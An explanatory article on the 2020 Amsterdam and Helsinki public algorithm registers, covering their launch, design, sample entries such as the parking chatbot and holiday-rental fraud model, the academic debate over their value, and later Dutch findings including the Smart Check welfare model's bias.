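# The Amsterdam and Helsinki algorithm registers of 2020 and the Eurocities standard built on them

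## What a public algorithm register is and how the first two began

A public algorithm register is a searchable website where a public authority describes the algorithmic systems it uses, including what each one does, what data goes into it and who is responsible for it. On 28 September 2020, at the Next Generation Internet policy summit, Amsterdam and Helsinki each launched one and described the two as the first in the world. Amsterdam called its site the Algorithm Register, and Helsinki called its site the AI Register. Both ran on software from Saidot, a Finnish startup, and both began with a handful of city services such as chatbots and parking checks. In January 2023 Eurocities, a network of European cities, published a common data format for such registers and named these two as its model.

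The idea has spread well beyond the two cities. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) counted 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide, some of them run by universities and campaign groups. Canada's federal government opened a register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its dataset of 409 systems.

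### The launch and the people behind it

The summit was held online, and VentureBeat reported that its organisers included the European Commission and the City of Amsterdam, which was presenting its register there. Touria Meliani, the deputy mayor in charge of the city's digital policy, tweeted that day that "everyone has the right to know" which algorithms the city uses and how they work (translated from the Dutch by Katia B. in *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*). Aik van Eemeren, the city's head of public technology, asked for suggestions on the register, which was still in beta, and promised that it would eventually include all of the city's algorithms, according to The Next Web (2020).

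Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, told Silicon Canals that the city did not expect everyone in Amsterdam to look at the register. He was counting on the thousands of residents who work in the technology industry. He also said that publication would affect the city's own work, because it "forces us to apply a certain level of hygiene in our code".

In Helsinki, mayor Jan Vapaavuori talked mostly about services. In a statement printed by Analytics India Magazine, he said he hoped that Helsinki would make better use of digital technology than any other city, with AI helping to offer services at any hour and in any place. He also said the city was proud to tell everyone openly what it uses AI for. Pasi Rautio, the project manager who led the city's work on data and AI, gave the reason for the register. Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*,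 quotes him as saying that the city can use AI widely only if it keeps residents' trust, and that it was trying to strengthen this trust through "the greatest possible openness".

A city may publish a register because residents have a right to know or because it wants their trust, and these reasons can conflict. An entry that alarms or angers residents looks like a failure if the purpose is trust, but the city still owes it to them if they have a right to know. Neither city really chose between the two reasons. The City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* page also says that everyone should have access to understandable information about how algorithms affect their lives, which is close to Meliani's position.

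Saidot's founder and chief executive, Meeri Haataja, had started the company out of frustration. In *AI registers*, Modjeska (2020) quotes her on seeing how important AI transparency was and "not being able to find too many meaningful ways to act on it". Saidot's product combined a back end for documenting systems, the register itself and an interface for publishing it, which the company hosted. Modjeska, an industry analyst, knew of no other vendor in the field.

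Haataja explained in The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* that city departments were, for the time being, registering systems voluntarily to build and keep citizens' trust. The same article describes a difference in scope, which the registers' names partly reflect. Amsterdam's register covered software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or give advice. Helsinki's covered machine learning and also simpler programs that residents might consider AI but experts might not.

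The two registers launched on 28 September 2020. Meliani's tweet carries that date, The Next Web and VentureBeat both reported the launch as that day's news, and Wray's article followed on 29 September. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success*, published on the Dutch government website Digital Government on 7 April 2026, wrongly puts their founding "as early as 2019". The error may have arisen because preparations began that year. Linda van de Fliert, an innovation officer in Amsterdam, told Silicon Canals that work on the register had begun at the end of 2019. TheMayor.eu gives 24 September for the announcement, but no other report from the time supports that date.

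As far as anyone has shown, the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers were the first public websites with a page for each system, but earlier efforts had the same aim. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena point to France's Digital Republic law of 2016, which requires that people be told explicitly whenever a decision about them rests on algorithmic processing. The law also requires certain public bodies to publish the rules that define the main algorithms behind such decisions. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to document and assess its automated decision systems, but according to VentureBeat, members complained that they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies were using.

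### The SyRI ruling

The registers appeared a few months after a Dutch court struck down a government system, partly because outsiders could not see how it worked. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), was a legal instrument that let the national government link files from different authorities and analyse them for signs of benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The authorities used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods, according to Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*. Several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of threats to the human rights of the poorest, according to the American Society of International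 Law (ASIL).

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against the state. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, because fraud erodes the public support on which social security depends, and it agreed that the government should use new technical means to fight it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and permits interference only where a democratic society needs it. The court held that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the benefits and the intrusion. The state's legislation must therefore provide a framework for weighing all the interests "in a transparent and verifiable manner", and people must be able to expect reasonable respect for their private life. The SyRI legislation failed that test, and the court declared the relevant provisions to have no binding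 effect.

The Hague District Court ruled against the SyRI legislation because it lacked a fair balance, according to the court's own summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The court also found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". VentureBeat's report on the registers instead attributed the ruling to discrimination against immigrants and people on low incomes, and Nazir also mentions a substantial risk of discrimination.

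Van de Fliert's team had started work on the Amsterdam register before the court ruled, so the project did not begin as a response to this judgment. Baron and van de Fliert traced it to a digital agenda that the city had presented three years earlier. Under that agenda Amsterdam set purchasing conditions for the algorithms it was going to use, and then, van de Fliert said, "we wanted to be transparent ourselves as well". SyRI was also a national system, so a register of the city's own software would not have covered it, and Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, doubt that such a secretive government would have listed it anyway. Still, the ruling changed what was at stake, because a court had now treated opacity as a defect serious enough to help bring down a law.

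### The 2020 white paper

*Public AI Registers* (2020), a white paper, explains the thinking behind both registers. Amsterdam Smart City names its three authors as van de Fliert, Rautio and Haataja, one from each partner. In their summary, the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki define the AI register as a "standardised, searchable and archivable way to document the decisions and assumptions" that people make while developing, implementing, managing and dismantling an algorithm.

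The 2020 definition covers the whole life of a system and the choices a city makes about it, such as why it picked this data, what it assumed about the people in the data, and what it changed later. In a later chapter, Meijen and Gujela describe a public algorithm register more narrowly, as a freely accessible database with information on each algorithm's scope, purpose and function. An authority could satisfy that description by writing down what its software does today. "Archivable" matters in the 2020 definition because a resident who wants to contest something a city did two years ago needs the description that applied then, and the city may since have switched the system off.

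Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio start from the premise that democratic governments are open and let the public voice opinions on what government does and how it uses public authority. Their main argument is that when a government automates an action with an algorithm, it is still the government acting, so the same openness should apply. They conclude that every citizen should have access to understandable, up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives and about the grounds for algorithmic decisions. They think governments have yet to meet that expectation, and they propose making documentation a standard procedure in every government AI project. The authority would produce the information together with its technology suppliers and publish it.

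Anyone who accepts the second step will find it hard to limit it to high-stakes systems. A city acts through a chatbot that answers questions about maternity care just as it does through a fraud model, so the white paper asks for transparency about all of an authority's algorithmic systems. The French law is narrower because its duties apply to decisions about individuals. The last step is easier to resist, since one can agree that the public may judge automated government and still doubt that documenting a system leads anyone to scrutinise it. The white paper itself presents this step as a hope that the register will become a catalyst for democratic participation and a platform for mutual trust.

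For each system, the white paper asks authorities to disclose eight aspects. The short explanations here follow the way the cities and the press described the registers at launch:

- purpose and impacts: what the system is for and whom it affects
- accountability: which department and which person answer for it
- datasets: the data that the system learns from or works with
- data processing: the operating logic that leads from the data to a result
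- non-discrimination: how the authority guards against unequal treatment
- human oversight: where in the process a civil servant checks or decides
- risks and their mitigation measures: what could go wrong and what the authority does about it
- explainability: whether a person can understand how or why the system reached a result

Only some of these are technical. Accountability and human oversight describe how an office works, which an engineer could not learn from reading the code.

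The information is meant for public debate, independent auditors and individual citizens. Public debate needs an overview in plain language, while auditors need enough detail about data and risks to check the authority's account. An individual usually wants to know about one decision, but a register entry describes a system in general. A driver with a parking fine can learn from the register how the city's scanning works, but not why it flagged that particular car. Both cities layered the pages to serve these different readers, with a quick overview first and more detailed information beneath it.

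Haataja also had a commercial interest in the argument. The white paper recommends a documentation framework "ready for any government organisation to take into use", and Saidot sold software for this. SoftwareReviews' *AI Registers* reports that the company offered public bodies a free year of its back end if they signed up before the end of 2020. This is a reason to treat the optimism about how readily other governments could adopt registers as partly a sales pitch, though it does not invalidate the reasoning.

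### What a register is not

Authorities document their software in several other ways, which are easy to confuse. Unlike most of these, a register covers many systems at once and is written for people with no technical or legal training.

Published source code shows the instructions a program follows, but not why an authority runs the program or what its staff do with the output. The code can also be published in a form that is hard to analyse. Penicaud, Domagala and Chignard recount that the code of APB, the algorithm for admissions to French higher education, first came out in 2016 as scanned PDF files, so developers had to retype it before they could analyse it. Amsterdam treated code as a supplement and linked to it from register entries where possible.

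A model card is a short document in which developers describe a single trained model, typically its intended uses, measured performance and known limits. A register entry describes the whole system as the authority uses it, including the people around it. Some of the simpler programs that Helsinki was willing to list would contain no trained model, so a model card could not describe them.

An impact assessment is an analysis of the harm a system might do. An authority carries one out before deployment, while it can still change the design or drop the plan. European data protection law requires one form of impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. A register entry can report that an assessment took place and its outcome, but writing the entry does not assess the harm. The Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026) explicitly warns that a register should not replace impact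 assessments and risk management.

Article 30 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep an internal record of how they handle personal data, called the record of processing activities. They must show it to the data protection regulator on request, but the GDPR does not require them to publish it. The record also leaves out any system that uses no personal data, even if that system greatly affects how a city runs.

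## What the registers listed and what an entry said

At launch, the two registers described eight systems, five in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam. Most answered questions or sorted things. Only two, both in Amsterdam, helped the city penalise people.

### The eight systems

Three of Helsinki's systems were chatbots that answered questions about city services. One covered parking. Another, for the health centres, gave general information about illnesses and directed people to the right place for treatment. It was a pilot and worked only in Finnish, according to the City of Helsinki's *Healthcare chatbot is available around the clock*. The third, the maternity clinics' NeRo, had been running since March 2019. Parents could ask it about pregnancy and about small children's growth, teeth, speech and diet, according to the city's *Children’s health care questions answered 24/7*.

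The fourth system, Obotti, was a set of six chatbots that recommended books at Oodi, the city's central library. Each chatbot had its own theme. Librarians chose the keywords for each theme, and a language model from the company HeadAI matched them and the reader's stated interests to descriptions of available books. The City of Helsinki's *Oodi’s book recommendation service Obotti* lists the risk that a librarian could pick keywords that steer a bot towards offensive recommendations. As safeguards, the city says that the software accepts only keywords it has already been taught and that only designated staff may teach it.

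Helsinki's fifth system distributed library stock among branches. The city's libraries had replaced their separate collections with a shared one of about 1.8 million items, so a returned book no longer had a home branch. Software from the Danish company Lyngsoe Systems, which the libraries introduced in May 2019, tracks items by radio tags and works out which branch should get them. It handles no personal data about borrowers, according to the City of Helsinki's *Intelligent material management system*.

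Amsterdam's first system was parking control. According to Kmeta.bg's *Helsinki and Amsterdam with first ever AI registries* (2020), which summarised the entry two days after launch, cars with cameras drove past the city's 150,000 official parking spaces and image recognition software read the number plates. The city then checked each plate against the National Parking Register, a database of who has paid or holds a permit. Amsterdam's descriptions now also appear in a Dutch government register with the same name, the Algorithm Register. The September 2025 version there, Algorithm Register's *Fiscal enforcement*, adds that before a fine is issued, an inspector checks the photos for an innocent explanation, such as a driver unloading, and a colleague visits the spot if the photos leave doubt. Drivers have six weeks to object and can see the picture of their plate.

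The second Amsterdam system routed complaints about public space, such as rubbish on a pavement. Residents used to pick a category from a long list, and a wrong choice sometimes delayed their report. According to the Algorithm Register's *Reports public space*, also in a version from September 2025, the city trained a classifier on 300,000 past reports. The software gives more weight to distinctive words like "rubbish" than to common ones like "the", then estimates which category fits best. If its certainty is below 40%, a member of staff chooses the category.

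The third system estimated the probability that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists.

### Helsinki's parking chatbot, heading by heading

The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* is undated, so its wording may have changed since 2020. Its layout matches what Wray described the day after launch.

The entry opens with an overview in fairly plain language. The chatbot answers questions automatically on the city's parking website and is meant to help people find what they need faster than by searching the site. Another stated purpose is to try out new technology. The software identifies the topic of a question and replies along "rule-based discussion paths", using open data and, if the user consents, the user's location.

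The contact details then list the Urban Environment Division as the responsible department and IBM as the external supplier. The city names a member of staff for inquiries and gives an email address and a phone number. The rest of the entry is under five headings that the reader clicks to expand.

Under "Datasets", the city lists the data the chatbot learns from and uses. The city's own service experts supplied sample customer questions containing no personal data. The city trains the chatbot on these questions and also uses some of them to test it. The entry doesn't make clear whether the chatbot has already learned from the test questions, in which case the results would overstate how well it performs. The chatbot gets facts about particular places from the city's map service, which holds addresses, parking meters, payment zones and the boundaries of resident parking areas. The city also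 keeps logs of conversations, which staff read to find weak answers. It deletes the logs after six months, but that period seems to start only when staff have finished analysing them, so a conversation could stay on file for longer. The city keeps statistics such as usage and response rates after the logs are deleted.

The "Data processing" section describes how the chatbot works. It runs on IBM's Watson Assistant, hosted in a data centre in Frankfurt, and uses machine learning to interpret questions. When it cannot answer, the customer can move to a human adviser. The section also includes a diagram of the architecture and a short passage on performance. The city states that it evaluates quality continuously and records how many of all questions were answered correctly, but it gives no results.

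Under "Non-discrimination", the city discusses only language. The chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English but does not correct spelling mistakes, which the city admits may limit its use by non-native speakers. The city does not mention disabled users under this heading, although it acknowledges in the Obotti entry that accessibility needs more work.

According to the "Human oversight" section, the software collects topics it could not answer and passes them to city experts, who write new discussion paths and also review feedback and logs. All of this happens after the conversation, so nobody checks an answer before a driver acts on it.

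The last and most informative heading, "Risk management", covers three risks. People may type in personal data that the chatbot didn't ask for, so the system automatically deletes social security numbers and email addresses from the logs, and staff remove what it misses. An attacker might overload the service, which the supplier is responsible for preventing. The chatbot might also give wrong advice that leads a driver to park illegally and have to pay. City staff monitor the discussion paths and the underlying information to reduce this risk, and a driver who has paid because of the chatbot's mistake can make a claim online, by post, by email or in person.

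A driver could easily miss that remedy without the entry, but it may still be hard to use. People can use the chatbot without identifying themselves, and the city strips identifying details from the logs, so it may be unable to connect a stored conversation with the person making the claim. A driver without a screenshot could struggle to prove the claim.

The most obvious omission is an accuracy figure. The city records how many answers are correct, so it presumably had one to publish. Without it, a resident cannot tell whether the chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong or one in five. Amsterdam's 2025 entry for the complaint classifier gives an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. F1 reflects both how often the software is right when it picks a category and how many of that category's reports it finds. Helsinki also leaves out how many people use the chatbot, what it costs and whether anyone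 has made a claim over bad advice. There is no heading for explainability, the last of the white paper's eight aspects.

### Amsterdam's holiday-rental model

Amsterdam's holiday-rental model was the hardest case on either register, because it helped the city choose whom to investigate. Because housing is scarce, Amsterdam lets residents rent their homes to tourists for no more than 30 nights a year and to no more than four people at a time, and requires them to notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations, but inspectors have limited time.

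The city's executive board approved a trial of the model in February 2020, the same month as the SyRI ruling. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020) reported that officials would prioritize any address where the model estimated the chance of fraud at above 50%. It also reported that legal experts thought councils could still use algorithms after SyRI if they were transparent and limited in their approach. The law therefore came much closer to requiring a public description of this model than of a book recommender.

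The cited version of the Algorithm Register entry *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* dates from 10 September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. The original wording may have differed, but Kmeta.bg's 2020 summary already mentions that the model drew on five years of housing fraud cases and helped staff prioritise reports.

The city lists the data it used. It took the occupants' names, dates of birth and death, and the dates when they moved in or out from the population register, and the type of dwelling, its floor area and the number of rooms from the buildings register. The case files showed who had handled earlier reports, whether the person reporting was anonymous, what investigators found and why they closed the case. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used these data to calculate a probability. A second method, SHAP, calculated how much each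 factor had raised or lowered that probability, and staff saw these factors next to the result.

The city states that there is "no automated decision-making". Staff choose which reports to look into first, and a supervisor and an enforcer establish whether an illegal rental took place. To stop staff from trusting the model too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and ran workshops. It also acknowledges that the model has a "substantial influence" on the order of investigations. How much that matters depends on whether inspectors eventually investigate every case. In a post by its data scientists, the City of Amsterdam says that in principle they do. But according to the same post, staff use the model's probability, along with other information, to decide whether to visit a person at all.

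The 2025 entry has no section on bias. Under risk management, the city promises measures to ensure that the risk estimates are not based on chance, which concerns reliability rather than equal treatment. The field for naming an impact assessment is empty, although the city classes the model as an "impactful" algorithm and links to a further document about it. The launch version probably had more, since VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments* reported that each entry explained how the city had assessed the algorithm for potential bias or risks.

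In the City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, an undated series written after the pandemic had interrupted some inspections, four data scientists explain how they tested the model for bias. They concentrated on false positives, addresses the model flagged where there was no illegal rental, because an unnecessary investigation burdens the resident. For each pair of groups, they divided one group's false-positive rate by the other's. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and they accepted anything between 0.8 and 1.25, a range based on the "four-fifths" rule from American discrimination cases.

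Their first test used the most recent fifth of the cases and went badly, with ratios that were on average 0.40 away from 1. Every recent case began with a report, whereas some older ones came from other kinds of inspection work, and the team suspected that this difference was the cause. On a random mix of old and new cases, the average distance fell to 0.16. When the team removed the cases without reports from that mix, it rose to 0.31. They concluded that the city should not rely on reports alone to open cases.

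The team then used the mixed cases to test individual characteristics. The model made more errors against addresses where only men lived, so the team removed the information on sex, which had contributed little to the predictions. Age scored 1.11, within the accepted range, but they removed it too. Nationality and country of birth, which the model never used, also passed. The team could not test for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, skin colour or social class because the city had no data on them.

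The 2025 entry mentions none of this, so an outsider reading it would have no reason to ask about it. The omission matters because the city says the model calculates a probability only when a new report comes in, which is close to the situation where its own data scientists had measured the larger disparity. The final model may have done better, since the team changed it after those first tests, and reports from rental platforms may differ from neighbours' reports. The entry also still lists date of birth among the data, without explaining whether the model uses it.

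### Design choices and their costs

Describing whole systems was clearly right for the holiday-rental model, because its effect on residents depended on what inspectors did with the probability it produced, which a description of the random forest alone would have missed. But it isn't always obvious where a system ends. The scan-car entry covers the city's cameras, a parking company that reviews the images, the municipal tax authority and a national database whose own algorithm the reader has to look up elsewhere. Parts that belong to a supplier can also go unexplained. Helsinki describes the operating logic of its library system in two sentences, naming Lyngsoe's "Intelligent Distribution Algorithm", stating its general purpose and noting that the company owns it.

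According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, Amsterdam's procurement terms required every supplier to disclose a system's purpose, how the supplier was developing and applying it, and the data involved, so that the city could check the system and inform the public. Suppliers could keep technical details such as source code confidential unless the city needed them for an audit or to explain a decision to the person affected.

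The two layers of detail are meant to suit both casual visitors and auditors, but the overview, which most visitors will probably read first, is mostly about benefits. In the parking chatbot's entry, the risk that wrong advice could cost a driver money appears only under the last of the five headings.

Because the registers used free text, the same layout could describe a chatbot or a logistics system, and civil servants could fill it in without learning a technical format. They could also write as much or as little as they liked. Helsinki rates the risk of both Obotti and the library system as low, but it explains the rating only for Obotti, over several paragraphs. The library entry's non-discrimination section is mostly about fairness between branches. Two later entries, the City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot* and *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into*, repeat the parking chatbot's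 passage on performance word for word, along with its sentences on spelling errors, so readers learn little from that text about any one of the three chatbots. Prose answers are also hard to sort or count across systems, a problem that fixed fields in a common schema could reduce.

At the foot of each Helsinki entry, the city asks "Was this information useful?" The white paper expressed hope for democratic participation, and Wray reported that residents could give feedback and join research to influence future systems. A feedback form costs little to run, and anyone can use it. But this question is about the quality of the page, so a resident who thinks the city should not run the system at all has to say so another way.

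Saidot's platform gave both cities working registers with a similar structure, so neither had to build its own. It also made them dependent on one company for the software behind a public record. Modjeska knew of no competitor at the time, so a city that stopped working with Saidot would have had to build a replacement itself. One aim of Amsterdam's procurement terms was to avoid this kind of dependence on a single vendor.

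Voluntary listing probably shaped the registers more than any of these choices. It let the cities open with what they had ready, and departments did not have to fear a sudden inspection of everything they ran. Ger Baron told Silicon Canals that Amsterdam deliberately started with three uses that are "very visible and affect everyone in Amsterdam". But DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* reported more than thirty AI projects under way in the two cities. Some of those may have been early pilots with nothing yet to describe. Even so, the cities had chosen the eight systems themselves, and residents could not see what had been left out.

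A complete list would have been difficult to compile in any case. Helsinki's Pasi Rautio later pointed out that the city employs almost 40,000 people, as the law firm Burges Salmon reported in a discussion of which systems belong in a register. In an organisation of that size, someone has to find out what software the departments use and then decide which of it counts as AI.

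## Whether the registers made the cities accountable

A city is accountable for a system if people outside the department that runs it can demand an explanation, judge the answer and bring about some consequence. The registers provided part of the explanation. Within weeks of the launch, people disagreed about whether the rest of what accountability requires would follow.

### Floridi's case for the registers

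The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two sites in an editorial letter less than a month after they opened, and Cath and Jansen quoted the letter at length in their reply.

Floridi starts by pointing out that the software did ordinary work, checking parking and sorting complaints. He regards AI as a utility for running increasingly complex cities, though an unusual one, because it supplies what he calls "mindless agency" for jobs that would otherwise need human intelligence. On this view, a city can govern AI much as it governs its other services, with rules and habits it already has.

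Floridi thought the registers help because they show residents that the cities use algorithms for ordinary tasks such as checking parking, not for anything out of science fiction. Residents would then come to see such software as a normal part of the city. He also expected that the two cities could easily add more services and that other cities could copy the idea.

Finally, Floridi thought that because a register lets people watch what the city does with AI, the fact "that someone may be watching" would influence officials' decisions from the start, even if nobody looked. This is the most useful part of his argument for the two cities, since Amsterdam's technology chief did not expect most residents to visit the site. But it only works if the city lists the systems that could embarrass it and discloses what is embarrassing about them, and the city decides whether to do either.

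Floridi did not think openness alone would produce trust. He also wanted feedback to have consequences and residents to have a say while a city was still planning a service.

### Cath and Jansen's reply

Cath and Jansen, who had both done doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands, reject the idea of AI as a neutral utility because a city has power over its inhabitants and exercises it through software too. Their example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Dutch worries about AI were therefore well-founded worries about the state rather than fears drawn from films like The Terminator.

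This is a strong answer to the claim that ordinary software is harmless, but a weaker one to the claim that existing rules can govern AI, because the court that stopped SyRI relied on an existing rule, the right to private life.

Cath and Jansen agree that the registers would make AI look ordinary, and they object to that. The cities had chosen eight entries, which they call largely uncontentious, and listed nothing on law enforcement or welfare. (That description fits Amsterdam's holiday-rental model poorly, since the model helped pick people to investigate.) The registers also left out systems that companies and other authorities ran in the same streets. Amsterdam's register described the city's own scan cars but not the commercial ones, and it didn't mention that the police had tested facial recognition in places where the city was monitoring crowds. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics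 theater", comparing it to security theatre, visible measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

Some of those gaps exist because a city's authority is limited. Amsterdam, for example, could not have published police systems without the cooperation of the police. Even so, a resident who assumes the register gives a full account of AI in Amsterdam is misled.

They also object to registering a system only after building it. By then the city has already decided to use the system, so the public can discuss safeguards but not whether the city needed it. Floridi also wanted residents involved earlier, so on this point they are closer to him than they admit.

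Cath and Jansen argue that public scrutiny seldom changes much by itself. In practice, a small, underfunded group of experts, campaigners and journalists does the scrutinizing. Many of them, including Cath and Jansen, were doing this work before the registers existed and doubted that the entries contained enough information to hold anyone to account. Municipal staff told the two researchers that they knew about these limits.

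### The distancing monitor

In the summer of 2021, while Cath and Jansen were getting their article published, Amsterdam removed an entry from its register's homepage. The entry described a monitor used during the pandemic to show passers-by whether they were keeping 1.5 metres apart. It was one of two entries removed from the homepage that year. Its page stayed online for anyone who had the address, but Cath and Jansen could find no explanation for the change.

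They describe the monitor as gait recognition for enforcing the distancing rule, which appears to be wrong. Gait recognition can identify people by how they walk, so its use would have been a serious matter. According to the University of Amsterdam's *ABS PhD student takes to the streets with 1,5 metre monitor* (2021), the developer, Maarten Sukel, connected a webcam and an LED screen to YOLO, a widely used model for detecting objects in images. The software estimated distances from reference points such as paving stones and covered people's faces with coloured smileys. In its list of frequently asked questions, *De 1.5m meter*, the Municipality of Amsterdam gives the thresholds as red below 1.4 metres and green above 1.6. The city also states that the monitor could not lead to a fine and that it kept no images, only anonymous counts of passers-by and of how many kept their distance.

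Both accounts come from the people who ran the monitor. But they had published its source code, which they would have been unlikely to do if it secretly used gait recognition. Cath and Jansen linked to the register entry, so either the city described the technology poorly there or Cath and Jansen misread it.

Their point about the disappearance doesn't depend on the technology. The city called the monitor temporary and may simply have finished using it. But the 2020 white paper had promised an archivable record, and in April 2026 the monitor was also missing from Amsterdam's list in the Dutch national register, although that list includes other retired systems, such as Public Eye, which counted pedestrians on Dam Square.

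### Which systems the cities went on to list

Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive uses of AI were unlikely ever to appear in the registers. This turned out to be wrong for Amsterdam's own systems.

Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced its management costs, according to Digital Government. The city had 61 entries there in April 2026, according to Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, and 69 by 5 June, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). The April entries include several welfare systems, such as one that helps the city deduct other income from social assistance and another that can award a benefit automatically based on an applicant's answers. Others concern enforcement, such as an abandoned model for detecting illegal subletting of social housing, and a face scan that compares people's faces when they register with the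 authorities, to catch impostors. The city also lists data analysis used to decide where to put surveillance cameras.

Helsinki's list has grown much less. In September 2026, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* listed nine systems, up from five at launch. Eight are chatbots, counting the library's book recommender, and the ninth distributes library stock. The city marks the chatbot about outdoor activities as no longer in use. Hester, the chatbot closest to a sensitive field, answers questions about health and social services and seems to have absorbed the earlier health-centre and maternity chatbots. None of the nine systems helps the city decide who gets a benefit or whom to inspect.

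The forecast held in Helsinki, though perhaps only because the city had no such systems. Outsiders can't tell from its list. The totals are a poor measure of how much AI each city uses, because Amsterdam counts far more kinds of software than Helsinki does, including groundwater modelling and a tool that finds lampposts.

Amsterdam's longer list also has gaps. The city classes 32 of the 61 systems as "impactful" but has left the impact assessment field empty for 11 of them, including the face scan. Someone may still have assessed those systems, but residents cannot tell from the list. The objection about timing also largely stands, because the list gives only the date of each entry's latest edit, and readers cannot tell whether the city described a system before using it or long afterwards.

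### Smart Check

Amsterdam's abandoned welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, is the hardest test of the register because outsiders later learned what had happened to the model and can compare that with its register entry.

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out applications for social assistance that needed investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean rejection. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent eight months examining the model. According to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant to calculate a risk score, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The city had chosen a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It trained the model on past investigations, where more than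 half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In normal work, staff flagged only about 7%.

The city wanted the model to treat groups equally, but there are several ways to measure that. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
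| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. When the groups actually differ in how many applications need investigation, improving one measure generally worsens another. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

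To correct the bias, the city weighted past cases differently in training according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In tests, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. When the city used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and they were hardly better than before at finding problems. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the model.

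A reader of the register would learn almost none of this. In the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that it treats groups "more equally" on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. The city also describes the pilot as under way and promises to decide afterwards whether the new method is better. It last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after making that decision.

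These claims are worse than a blank field, because the city's own results contradict them. The most likely explanation is that someone changed the status and neglected to update the rest of the 2023 text. The entry does contain useful material that a critic could have started from, including the kinds of data the model used, the three employees who would handle a flagged application, and a link to the data protection assessment.

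The critics started with other sources, though. Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data under public records law in January 2023, before the pilot. The city complied immediately, which surprised journalists who had fought for over a year to get similar material in other investigations. The city later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was alarmed when he saw the plan in February 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center. He had been reviewing the city's AI systems as an informal adviser for nearly two years.

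Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, and it stopped the model when the results were bad. Floridi could reasonably cite both as support for his view, since officials who expect scrutiny might behave this way. But no one corrected the model's register entry, even though officials could expect people to read it.

### What Dutch officials and watchdogs reported

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, studied this question across Dutch registers. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) described the study's design while the work was in progress. She analysed five registers and related documents, and interviewed six managers responsible for registers, seven people at oversight authorities and seven at watchdog groups.

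In a study published in 2024, oversight authorities and watchdogs found the information in the registers of limited use. The researcher concluded that registers meant to produce outside accountability should be written for these intermediaries rather than for the general public. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment.

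The interim findings help explain the disappointment. Interviewees complained that the registers had no clear goal, intended audience or oversight. One recalled that the original purpose was to let citizens check that there was no unlawful discrimination, but said this had become so diluted that nobody could say what information would achieve it. A policy officer liked the idea of a debate with citizens but was still looking for a practical way to hold one.

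Yet Nieuwenhuizen also found what she called a disciplining effect. To fill in an entry, civil servants have to ask whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. In a separate example from Digital Government, an official at ACM, the Dutch consumer and markets regulator, said registration had forced her organisation to decide what it counted as an algorithm.

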